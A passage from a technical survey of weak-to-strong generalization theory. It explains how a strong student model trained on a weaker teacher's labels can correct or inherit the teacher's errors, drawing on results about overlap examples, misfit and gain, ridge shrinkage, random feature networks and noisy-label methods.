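If overlap examples matter this much, a developer who can pay for only some data should collect it where they are common. Shin and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In each of $T$ rounds, their algorithm draws a batch from the source $s$ with the highest score

$$\hat{o}(s) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n(s)}},$$

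where $\hat{o}(s)$ is the share of overlap examples detected in that source so far and $n(s)$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it. The second term favours sources that it has rarely tried. Over time, the share of overlap examples in the collected data approaches that of the best source.

In the language model experiments, the algorithm chose between two data sources over 25 rounds, one with 90% overlap examples and one with 10%. If the estimates are exact, the formula assigns 21 rounds to the better source, so about 77% of the collected data are overlap examples, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Students trained on the chosen data beat those trained on randomly chosen data on Amazon Polarity and on DREAM, which asks questions about dialogues. According to the paper, this gain should not be expected on every dataset, because some have few overlap examples and detection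 can be too noisy.

### A student trained by gradient descent

Oh et al. prove that a small neural network trained on weak labels can learn the hard features in artificial data. The counting example and the theorem by Shin and colleagues don't establish this, because the student in the example tallies labels and the theorem covers any student that meets its conditions, however we obtained it.

Each input has three patches in random order. Two carry signals about the class and one is random noise, much as a photograph of a dog might show a face, a tail and some grass. Each class has its own easy signal and its own hard signal, which appears with a plus sign in some inputs and a minus sign in others. The teacher is a linear network, so the two versions of a hard signal change its score by equal and opposite amounts, and it can do no better than guess on inputs that contain only hard signals.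 The student has a second layer and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones, so it can use separate units for the two signs.

The teacher trains on correct labels and learns the easy signals. It then correctly labels almost all easy-only and overlap inputs and half of the hard-only ones. In the simulation, 40% of the inputs were easy-only, 30% hard-only and 30% overlap, so the teacher's accuracy should be 85%, and it measured 85.1%.

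The student can fit its training labels in two ways. It can learn the signals, which recur across inputs, or memorize the noise patches, which are unique to each. When data are scarce, memorizing dominates, and the student ends up fitting every label, including the wrong ones. Whether it also learns the hard signal depends on the quantity

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p_b$ the share of overlap examples, $\|\nu\|$ the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the number of dimensions in a patch. Above a certain constant, the student's error on new inputs is close to zero. This is called benign overfitting, because fitting the wrong labels does no harm. Below another constant, the error stays above 12% of the share of hard-only inputs, so the student keeps part of the teacher's weakness.

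Because $p_b$ is squared, halving the proportion of overlap examples means the student needs four times as many labels, and therefore twice as many overlap examples. So the proportion of overlap examples matters as well as their number, whereas only the number mattered in the informal argument by Shin and colleagues.

We calculated that the quantity was about 0.5 in a simulation with 75 weak labels and 13.5 in one with 2,000. Both students fitted their training labels, but only the one trained on 2,000 labels beat its teacher on new inputs.

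This is consistent with the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a student that corrects its teacher must disagree with some of the teacher's labels. They measure disagreement over all the inputs the teacher could label, not just the training sample. The student here agrees with its teacher on the training inputs, whose noise it has memorized, and disagrees on new ones.

The theorem also requires overlap examples to outnumber hard-only ones by a large constant factor. The simulation used equal shares, so the effect seems to hold under broader conditions than the proof covers.

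### How a student loses what it has learned

With abundant data, the student learns the signals faster than it memorizes noise. Oh et al. prove that at some point early in training, the student gives the true answer on every training input, including mislabeled ones, and has almost no error on new inputs. In a simulation with 20,000 weak labels, the student's accuracy on new inputs came close to 100% while its agreement with the training labels was still about equal to the teacher's accuracy.

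Further training then raised the student's agreement with its training labels but lowered its accuracy on new inputs, often to about the teacher's level or below. Burns and colleagues saw similar peaks in accuracy with real models. Oh et al. do not prove that the decline occurs, but they offer an explanation based on how much each example affects the student.

With the logistic loss, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the student's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the example's label. Once the student is 98% sure of the true answers, this size is 0.02 for a correctly labelled example and 0.98 for a wrongly labelled one, so one wrong label has as much effect on the logit as 49 right ones.

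The correct labels on overlap examples do not prevent this, because the student can fit them using the easy signal alone. As the student becomes confident on these examples, they stop reinforcing the hard signal. Half of the hard-only examples have the wrong label, so on balance they do not reinforce it either.

A student trained on less data can fit the wrong labels by memorizing noise, which leaves the hard signal intact. In the simulations, the student with 2,000 labels outperformed its teacher at the end of training, while the student with 20,000 kept its gain only if training stopped early.

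The researchers also tested this on an altered version of MNIST. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, replaced the edges of each image with noise, and put two odd or two even digits side by side. The task was to tell odd pairs from even ones. Dim digits served as the hard signal, so a pair with one bright and one dim digit was an overlap example. The table gives averages over five runs.

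| Weak labels | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | 2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | 2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | 0.69 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts for students trained for a long, fixed time. However, the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs, so the decline could be due to chance.

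### What pretraining supplies

The student in this theory starts from random weights and has to learn the hard signal from weak labels, but large language models have usually learned a great deal about a task before they see any. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model a student that already knows the hard part from pretraining because many tasks share it. The student retains this knowledge and learns only the easy, task-specific part from its teacher. Their analysis covers a single training step.

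Awano and Suzuki assume less prior knowledge in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their models predict rewards, and each task's reward depends on one direction in a $d$-dimensional space. Pretraining gives the student a smaller $s$-dimensional subspace that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. The student generates its own inputs, mostly within the subspace, and trains on a transformed version of the teacher's scores. It finds the direction in roughly $s^{3/2}$ steps, however large $d$ is.

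The guarantee only holds down to an error of about

$$\mathcal{E} = \max\{\varepsilon_w,\ \tilde\varepsilon_w,\ 1 - \lambda\},$$

where $\varepsilon_w$ is the teacher's average error in predicting the reward, $\tilde\varepsilon_w$ measures how far the teacher's own features are from the right direction, and $1-\lambda$ is the share of the student's inputs that belong to other tasks. If the teacher's two errors are 0.02 and 0.03 but 10% of the inputs are off-task, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.1, and a better teacher would not lower it.

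Since $\mathcal{E}$ is never smaller than the teacher's errors, the theorem does not show that the student corrects its teacher on the task. For Awano and Suzuki, the gain is that the student learns the task while keeping features for other tasks, which the specialized teacher lacks. In a simulation with $d = 1024$ and $s = 128$, the student's units for the new task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction after 10,000 steps, while the units for another task kept their alignment of about 1.0. With ordinary training on correct labels and inputs from the whole space, the model had not finished learning the new task after 20 million steps, and the other task's units had moved towards the new direction. The paper analyses the features but not the final layer that turns them into a prediction.

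Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for a sufficiently hard target, a student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining can place the student close enough to the true direction for training to move it the rest of the way. The proof guarantees this for starting angles up to a limit of 0.6° to 6.1°, depending on the activation function. In simulations, training worked from as far as about 50° away.

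Training then brings the bound on the student's squared distance from the truth down towards a floor of

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}.$$

The first term comes from the randomness of individual training steps and shrinks with the step size $\delta$. In the second, $\phi$ measures how far the teacher's errors distort the average training step, and $\mu$ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. The bound only limits the student's error from above, so it does not by itself prove that the student beats the teacher. In the simulations, students with a good start quickly beat their teacher and levelled off, but then their error slowly rose back towards the teacher's.

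Yao and colleagues also tested students at different stages of pretraining, with 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, on preferences between chat replies. About the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to beat a 1-billion-parameter teacher. Later versions did better, until the gains levelled off. Their accuracy closely followed how well a linear probe could predict the right answer from the pretrained features, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. But the student was a linear classifier on frozen features, so we would expect the two to rise together under almost any theory. The result does show that size alone isn't enough for a larger model to beat its teacher without the features it learns in pretraining.

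### Overlap and expansion compared

Both accounts apply when a wrongly labelled hard-only input has correctly labelled neighbours that share its hard feature. The expansion account assumes that the student treats certain inputs alike, whatever the reason. The overlap account is meant to explain how the student comes to do so, and can therefore predict how the mix of training data affects this. But it has to assume that the teacher goes wrong mainly because an input lacks an easy feature.

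That assumption fails when an easy feature is present but misleading, as in the review that calls a film "an incredible burden". If such cases are common, many overlap examples have wrong labels, and the student learns to rely on the misleading word. Expansion can still guarantee a correction if the student treats such reviews like their correctly labelled paraphrases.

The overlap account also predicts no gain if hard features never occur together with easy ones. Expansion might still allow a gain if the teacher does slightly better than chance on hard-only inputs. If the teacher is right on 55% of them and its errors look random to the student, the correct label is the more common one for each hard feature. The student can then learn it from hard-only examples, but needs about 100 times as many as it would if every label were correct.

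Neither account guarantees that the student will correct the teacher's errors if the teacher has a default answer for inputs without an easy feature and the student can detect when that feature is missing. The student can then learn one rule for reviews with a blunt word and another for reviews without one. It interprets the phrase about checking the time correctly in the first group and copies the teacher's default in the second. Adding overlap examples does not help such a student, because it does not apply what it learns from them to hard-only reviews.

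## Errors that lie outside what the student can represent

A student can copy its teacher's default answer only if its own features can express that default. A linear student trained with squared error copies exactly the part of the teacher's error that its features can represent, and none of the rest.

### Splitting the teacher's error

Squared error suits tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how many stars a reviewer gave a film. Let $y(x)$ be the true rating of review $x$, $g(x)$ the teacher's rating, and $e(x) = g(x) - y(x)$ the teacher's error. For any function $h$, let $\|h\|^2$ be the average of $h(x)^2$ over all reviews, so the teacher's mean squared error is $\|e\|^2$.

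The student keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only its final layer, so its predictions always belong to $S$, the set of weighted sums of those features. With unlimited weak labels, the student $f$ becomes the projection of the teacher $g$ onto $S$, which is the function in $S$ closest to $g$.

We can split any function into a member of $S$ and a remainder whose average product with every member of $S$ is zero. Split the error this way into $e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}$ and the truth into $y_{\text{in}} + y_{\text{out}}$. Projection keeps the first part of each and drops the second, so

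$$f = y_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{in}}.$$

Suppose for now that the student can represent the true ratings, so $y_{\text{out}} = 0$. Its error is then just $e_{\text{in}}$. The squares of the two parts add up as in Pythagoras's theorem, which gives

$$\text{teacher error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

Suppose half of the reviews are long and, independently, half use British spelling. The teacher rates long reviews 0.173 stars too high and short ones 0.173 too low, which adds 0.03 to its squared error. It also rates reviews with British spelling 0.245 stars too low and the others 0.245 too high, which adds 0.06. Its total error is 0.09. The student has a feature for length but nothing related to spelling. It learns to overrate long reviews and underrate short ones, so it keeps that error of 0.03. It does not learn the spelling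 error, because it cannot tell which reviews use British spelling.

A student with fixed cells, like the one in the ten-cell example, is a special case in which the projection averages the teacher's labels within each cell. If the true label in a cell is 1 and the teacher says 0 for 20% of the inputs, the student predicts 0.8. The teacher's mean squared error in that cell is 0.2, and the student's is 0.04. Rounding 0.8 to 1 removes the remaining 0.04, so a classifier can correct more of the teacher's error than the split alone implies.

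Random errors lie almost entirely outside $S$. The weak labels on $n$ training reviews form a list of $n$ numbers, and a student with $d$ features can produce only a $d$-dimensional set of such lists. If the errors are independent and equally noisy, an average share of $d/n$ falls inside that set, and the student inherits it. With 768 features and 12,000 labels, that share is 6.4%. Doubling the number of labels halves it but does not shrink the error on long reviews.

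The student also inherits the teacher's omissions. If the teacher ignores a feature that affects the true rating, its labels carry no information about that feature unless it correlates with something the teacher does use. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), which analyses linear regression with many features, finds that such omissions limit the student's performance and make it discard information it could have learned. It also finds that the student copies the teacher's precision on the directions it has learned and suppresses the teacher's noise on the rest.

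For the same reason, a student learns no hard features from overlap examples if it can represent the teacher's easy feature exactly and fits the teacher's labels completely.

### Misfit and gain

The misfit is the disagreement that remains between the trained student and its weak labels, here $\|f - g\|^2$. If the student can represent the truth, $g - f = e_{\text{out}}$, so the misfit is exactly the error that the student lost:

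$$\text{teacher error} - \text{student error} = \text{misfit}.$$

In the example, the teacher's error is 0.09, the student's is 0.03 and the misfit is 0.06. The training loss penalizes the student for the misfit, even though the misfit equals the student's improvement over the teacher.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general result. Their student may choose from any convex set of functions, which is a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear layers form such a set, with or without a limit on the size of the weights. The teacher can be any function. The gain is then at least the misfit, by the following argument.

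1. The student $f$ is the function in the set that is closest to the teacher $g$.
2. The truth $y$ is in the set too, so moving $f$ a small step towards $y$ gives another member of the set, which cannot be closer to $g$.
3. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way changes the squared distance from $g$ by $2t\langle f-g,\, y-f\rangle + t^2\|y-f\|^2$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the average product of two functions. For this never to be negative, however small $t$ is, $\langle f-g,\, y-f\rangle$ must be at least zero.
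4. Expanding the square gives $\|g-y\|^2 = \|g-f\|^2 + \|f-y\|^2 + 2\langle f-g,\, y-f\rangle$. The last term is not negative, so the teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

An untrained student also has a large misfit, but the theorem applies only after training has found the best fit in the set.

### When the student cannot represent the truth

Real students can rarely represent the truth exactly. Even correct labels then leave an error of $A = \|y_{\text{out}}\|^2$, which is the floor for any student with these features. The student's error is now $e_{\text{in}} - y_{\text{out}}$, and since the two parts have an average product of zero,

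$$\text{student error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2, \qquad \text{gain} = \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - A.$$

The student fails to learn the part of the teacher's error that it cannot represent, but it also fails to learn the part of the truth that it cannot represent. This second part sets a floor on the student's error. In our example, the teacher's error is 0.09. With a floor of 0.02, the student's error is 0.05, which is 0.04 lower than the teacher's. With a floor of 0.07, the student's error is 0.10, which is worse than the teacher's.

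The misfit no longer equals the gain. It becomes $\|y_{\text{out}} + e_{\text{out}}\|^2$, so

$$\text{misfit} = \text{gain} + 2A + 2\langle y_{\text{out}}, e_{\text{out}}\rangle.$$

The last term depends on how the two missing parts line up. With a floor of 0.02, the gain is always 0.04, but the misfit can be anything from 0.011 to 0.149. The theorem by Charikar and colleagues for this case adds an allowance proportional to $\sqrt{A}$, along with terms that shrink slowly as the number of weak labels grows. The allowance can be large even when the floor is small. For a floor of 0.01, the square root is 0.1, which is more than the teacher's whole error in our example.

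In the extreme case, the teacher is perfect and the student cannot match it, so the misfit is $A$ and the gain is $-A$. Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal by having an eight-layer network teach a two-layer one, and the misfit then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The reversal also occurred with the larger network as the student when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. They conclude that a model's strength should be judged by the quality of its representation, not its size.

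### How well misfit tracks gain in experiments

In their simulations with the usual roles, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. They then ran tests on three datasets of molecules labelled with physical properties such as solubility. The student was a linear layer on MolBERT, a language model pretrained on descriptions of molecules, and the teachers were much smaller versions of MolBERT with far less pretraining.

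They also tried choosing among students trained by different teachers by picking the one with the lowest teacher error minus misfit. On Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this correctly identified the best of eight students. That student's teacher error minus misfit was 0.897, and its true error was 1.071. If the students could represent the truth, their true error would be at most teacher error minus misfit, but for all eight it was higher, by 0.04 to 0.17. The misfit therefore ranked the students well but overstated how much they had gained. The rule also requires the teacher's true error, and the correct labels needed to measure that could be used to measure each student's error directly.

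### Classification and other losses

Language model experiments mostly use yes/no questions and cross-entropy loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities. For cross-entropy, the student's loss on the truth is at most the teacher's loss minus the misfit, which is now

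$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g) = f\log\frac{f}{g} + (1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{1-g},$$

averaged over the inputs, where $f$ and $g$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to "yes".

This guarantee requires two changes to the usual training. First, the student must minimize the KL divergence with its own probabilities as the first argument, whereas ordinary cross-entropy training puts the teacher's first. If the teacher is 99% sure and the student stays at 50%, the penalty is 1.61 in the new order and 0.64 in the usual one. If the student is 99% sure and the teacher is at 50%, these numbers swap. Compared with cross-entropy, the new loss penalizes the student less for being confident where the teacher is unsure, and more for doubting a confident teacher, whether or not the teacher is right.

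Second, the set of possible students must be convex. Logistic classifiers do not form a convex set, because the average of two of them is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ classifiers on the same features, which weakens the guarantee by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ with $c$ classes. They used $k = 100$, which is far too few for a useful guarantee on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the convexity assumption in a different way.

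In the tests on text, GPT-2 taught three larger models of the same family on four datasets. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and on each dataset the larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this mainly to the students being unable to represent the truth, since even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model, the misfit and the gain agreed much better. This result supports their explanation, but replacing the answers also removes from the test everything the student cannot learn.

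The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy, and a student can have a lower loss than its teacher while getting more questions wrong. Suppose that on ten two-choice questions, a teacher gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine and 0.1% on the tenth. It gets nine right, and its average loss is 0.79. A student that gives the right answer 49% every time gets all ten wrong, but its average loss is 0.71.

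### Teachers with equal errors and unequal value

Two teachers with the same error can produce very different students. Suppose the student can represent the truth, and a second teacher also has an error of 0.09, but 0.08 of it lies inside $S$. Its student has an error of 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the first teacher's student. A more accurate teacher can also produce a worse student than the first teacher does. For example, a third teacher with an error of 0.05, all of it inside $S$, produces a student with an error of 0.05.

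Li and Cai show that, with a floor of $A$, the student's error can take any value from $A$ to $A$ plus the teacher's error. With a floor of 0.02 and a teacher error of 0.09, that range is 0.02 to 0.11. In their example with an average teacher error of 5, the floor is 2, and the teacher's error is 4 in one direction and 1 in another. The student can represent only one of these directions. Its error is 2 + 1 = 3 if that is the direction with the smaller error, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it is the other.

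The same applies when a developer combines the labels of several teachers. The usual weights minimize the error of the combined labels, so they give little weight to a teacher with large errors, even if the student would have filtered those errors out. Li and Cai prove that the student's avoidable error, the part above the floor, can then be any number of times larger than with the best weights. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai used only synthetic data, and they leave open how often this happens with real models.

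### What unlabelled data cannot show

Training a student on each teacher and comparing all the predictions can't always show which teacher is better. Li and Cai construct two situations in which every such comparison looks the same but the right decisions are opposite.

Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be three independent fair coins that land on +1 or −1. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The first teacher's labels are $2u + z + v$, so its student predicts $2u + z$. The second teacher's labels are $-2u + z - v$, so its student predicts $-2u + z$. The truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in world A and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in world B. Without any correct labels, we can't tell which world we are in. The table gives the squared errors.

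| | Teacher 1 | Its student | Teacher 2 | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| World B | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

In world A, the student loses 1 when trained on the first teacher's labels and gains 3 when trained on the second's. In world B, these results are swapped. The misfit is 1 in all four cases, so it does not indicate whether the student improves on its teacher. Any method that lacks correct labels can determine this no better than chance in at least one of the two worlds.

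The best student comes from a weighted average of the two teachers' labels. In world A the weights are 5/8 for the first teacher and 3/8 for the second, which gives an error of 2, and in world B they are reversed. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method can guarantee a lower error without correct labels.

We can see what is missing from the formula for the gain, which holds for any student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels:

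$$\text{gain} = \|g\|^2 - \|f\|^2 - 2\langle y,\, g - f\rangle.$$

We can compute the first two terms from unlabelled inputs, but the last requires the average product of the truth and whatever the student failed to fit. For the first teacher, the first two terms are 6 and 5 in both worlds, while the average product is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, so the gains are −1 and 3, respectively.

If we knew that the student could represent the truth, the last term would be zero for a projection student, and we could compute the gain from the misfit without any true labels. We still would not know which teacher to use, because a worse teacher leaves more room for improvement. A student that reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.10 gains more than one that reduces it from 0.09 to 0.03, but its final error is higher.

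A few correct labels can supply the missing number. Li and Cai simulated deciding which teachers would help, with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 to 110 correct labels were enough, whether there were 2 teachers or 256. When the decisions were independent, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 teachers to 749 for 256. The number of labels needed to choose good weights depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student's representation.

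Labels also set a limit on how long weak teachers remain useful. In a model with Gaussian data, Li and Cai estimate that choosing weights for the teachers stops beating training on the correct labels alone at around

$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2 (d_{\text{eff}} - k)}{R}$$

labels. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the correct labels, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of the student's features that matter for the task, $k$ is at most one less than the number of teachers, and $R$ is the avoidable error of the best combination. With five teachers, a $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 500, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, that is about 1,000 labels.

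### Students that shrink what they learn

Many students do not project exactly. Ridge regression, for example, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. A student trained with this penalty can remove some error even if it can represent the teacher exactly.

Moniri and Hassani study a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression on the same features. The result depends on the teacher's penalty. They use the known best value, $\lambda_t^* = \sigma^2 d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of correct labels and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Their first simulation has $d = 500$, $n = 2{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so the best penalty is 0.25.

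- If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, the student never does better.
- If it is below and the student has more weak labels than features, a small enough penalty always makes the student better.
- If it is below and the student has fewer labels than features, the student needs a penalty within a certain range, and for some settings no penalty works.

Suppose a teacher trained without a penalty learns each weight with some noise, where the true weights have an average square of 1 and the noise has an average square of 0.5. The teacher's error is then 0.5 per feature. A student that shrinks every weight by a third loses a third of the true weight and keeps two thirds of the noise, so its error is 1/9 + (4/9) × 0.5 = 0.33, the lowest that any uniform shrinkage can reach. If the teacher has already shrunk its weights by a third, a student that does it again raises the error from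 0.33 to 0.41. The student improves on the first teacher only by making a correction that the teacher could have made itself.

In a second model, the student's penalty is lighter in a direction it learned in pretraining. The student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty if that direction is close enough to the truth, but not if it is unrelated to it. Like this analysis, *What Makes a Strong Model?* concludes that a student benefits from having learned the right directions more strongly than the others.

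*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, in ridge regression with random features, the student's error can fall at a faster rate than its teacher's as resources grow. It notes that this result does not hold for linear regression without a penalty.

Shrinkage also means that a student trained on weak labels can outperform the strong ceiling. In an example by Li and Cai, the true value is 1 and the student always predicts half its label. A student trained on a teacher's label of 2 is therefore perfect, while one trained on the correct label predicts 0.5. The PGR computed from squared errors is 1.33.

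### How far below the teacher's error a student can go

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a student that differs from its teacher only in being wider. Both are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, so training adjusts only the second. The student learns from the teacher, and its training stops early. The student's error is about the teacher's error to the power of 1.49 for networks with ReLU units, and about the square of the teacher's error for linear ones. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 gives a student error of about 0.001 for ReLU networks and 0.0001 for linear ones. They also prove that in this model, the student's error can never be of a smaller order than the square of the teacher's error.

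*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, from October 2026, explains where this limit comes from. Suppose that the truth has a total size of 1 and lies in a single direction, and that the teacher is too narrow to capture all of it and misses a share $\mu$ on average. Its error is then about $\mu$, which we can split into two parts:

$$\mu = \mu^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

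The first part is the systematic shortfall, which every teacher of that width has. The second is scatter, which depends on the teacher's particular random features. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the shortfall is 0.01 and the scatter is 0.09.

The student learns stronger directions faster. After training time $t$, it has copied a share $1 - e^{-\psi t}$ of the teacher's output in a direction with strength $\psi$. The scatter is spread over many weak directions, so a student that stops once it has learned the direction of the truth avoids most of it. It keeps the shortfall, because the labels consistently understate the truth by a share $\mu$ and the student cannot tell from them by how much. Its error is therefore at least 0.01, the square of 0.1. If training continues, the student copies the scatter as well and ends with the teacher's error.

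If the truth has parts in several directions, the limit still holds, because the average of the squared shortfalls is never smaller than the square of their average. The paper proves that ReLU students reach this limit for truths of a single degree of complexity, assuming that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which it supports with simulations. For truths that mix degrees, the student can fall short of the limit, because it would have to stop training at different times for different parts.

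### Students that fit every weak label

Early stopping and penalties both keep the student from fitting its labels completely. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, show that a student can generalize much better than its teacher even when it fits every weak label exactly and can represent the teacher.

In their model, the true label depends on one direction among a very large number of Gaussian features. The teacher trains on a small set of correct labels and learns so little that its accuracy on new inputs approaches 50% as the problem grows. It then labels a much larger set. The student is a linear classifier with the smallest weights that reproduce all of these labels. With too few weak labels, the student also ends up guessing, but once the number of labels passes a threshold, its accuracy approaches 100%.

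This works because the student's features emphasize a small group of directions that includes the true one. The solution with the smallest weights relies on these directions first, so it picks up the faint correct signal that the labels share. It matches the individual labels using the huge number of other features, spreading this part of the fit so thinly that it barely affects predictions on new inputs. In some settings, the student succeeds with many nearly random labels but fails completely when trained on the teacher's small set of correct ones.

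In Wu and Sahai's model, more weak labels help the student, while Zeinalpour and Najafi found that too many make the student inherit the teacher's errors. The two results are compatible because Wu and Sahai's model always has far fewer weak labels than features, so the student never has enough information to reproduce its teacher.

Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyse a student with more random features than its teacher. How much of the teacher's error the student filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student features. If labels are scarcer, the student improves only when their number is within a certain range, whereas if features are scarcer, more labels help. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study of language model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain even though the student was much larger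 than the teacher.

### Large models and changing features

The error is easy to split into parts inside and outside $S$ when the student is small and linear. In the experiment by Burns and colleagues where the student had all of its teacher's features, the teacher was in $S$, so $e_{\text{out}}$ was zero and the student had nothing to filter out. $S$ is harder to identify for a fine-tuned language model.

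If fine-tuning barely changes the weights, the model's output is approximately linear in those changes, and each parameter acts as a fixed feature. Wu and Sahai use this assumption to justify their linear models, as do Moniri and Hassani. But a large model then has billions of features, and $S$ contains practically every function that the teacher could compute, so the student filters out errors only because of limited data, short training or a bias toward small weights. Which directions a large model learns first therefore matters more than what it can represent.

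If the features change during training, the student's output is no longer linear in the labels, so the formulas of Li and Cai fail, and a teacher's errors can change which errors the student is able to copy. Moniri and Hassani note that the students in the 2023 experiments gained substantially more when the whole network was fine-tuned than when only the last layer was. With the human labels on photographs, however, fine-tuning the whole network led the student to learn many more of the errors. Linear theory predicts neither result. Oh et al. analyse a network that learns its features, and its early corrections and later decline resemble those of a linear student that learns the useful directions first.

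For fixed features, we can measure how much of the teacher's error is noise to a particular student. We compute the teacher's error on each input in a correctly labelled sample, then fit a linear model that predicts this error from the student's features. The student would inherit the share of the squared error that this model explains on new inputs. If that share is a third, as in the film example, the other two thirds is noise to this student. The sample has to be much larger than the number of features, since with 1,000 labelled inputs and 4,096 features the linear model could fit any errors in the sample perfectly.

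## Methods that model, filter or override the noise

A developer with no correct labels for a task cannot measure which of the teacher's errors the student will inherit. Research on noisy labels offers tools that don't need this measurement, such as losses that give less weight to suspicious labels, filters that discard them, and models of how the labeling errors arise. Burns and colleagues tried several of these tools in 2023, and most did not help.

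### Standard tools on weak labels

One tool was generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 for training on noisy labels. If the student gives a probability $p$ to an example's label, the loss is

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The example's effect on the student's logit is $p^q(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$, so labels that the student finds implausible count for less. For the earlier student that is 98% sure of the true answers, $q = 0.7$ cuts the effect of a wrong label from 49 times that of a right one to about 3 times.

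Even so, Burns and colleagues found no improvement over cross-entropy. By the cell argument, this may be because the robust loss makes the student more confident in a cell's majority label but does not change which label has the majority. In a cell where 40% of the labels are wrong, cross-entropy leads the student to give the right answer a probability of 0.60, and generalized cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ raises this to 0.79. If 60% are wrong, it lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.21.

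They also added random noise to the weak labels, hoping to make the teacher harder to copy. Students copied it less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. Random noise weakens the teacher's correct labels along with its mistakes. Stronger weight decay, dropout, limits on the size of the network update, and a penalty for answering a question and its paraphrase differently did not help either. The penalty encourages the robustness in Lang and colleagues' theorem, but it does not help if the teacher mislabels both versions. The researchers did not tune every method fully, so some might work with more tuning.

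Burns and colleagues tested confidence filtering by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping once their accuracy reached around 70% to 80%, even though the teacher's confidence predicted its accuracy well.

We can reproduce this pattern by counting how much each label is worth. If the errors are effectively random for the student, a label that is wrong with probability $\rho$ is worth about $(1-2\rho)^2$ as much as a correct one.

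| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy of the kept fifth | Value of all labels | Value of the kept fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The values are per original example, and the accuracies are invented. Filtering helps when the labels are poor because most of them carry almost no information. When the labels are better, filtering loses more information than it gains. With systematic errors, filtering could still help at higher accuracies, but only if the teacher is less confident when it makes them.

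*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies data in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer. Its method first trains the student on weak labels as usual, then retrains it with generalized cross-entropy on the examples it is most confident about. This selection removes a larger share of the examples that break the misleading pattern, and it strengthened the student's gains. The loss is the same one that failed in 2023, but the filter now uses the student's confidence instead of the teacher's.

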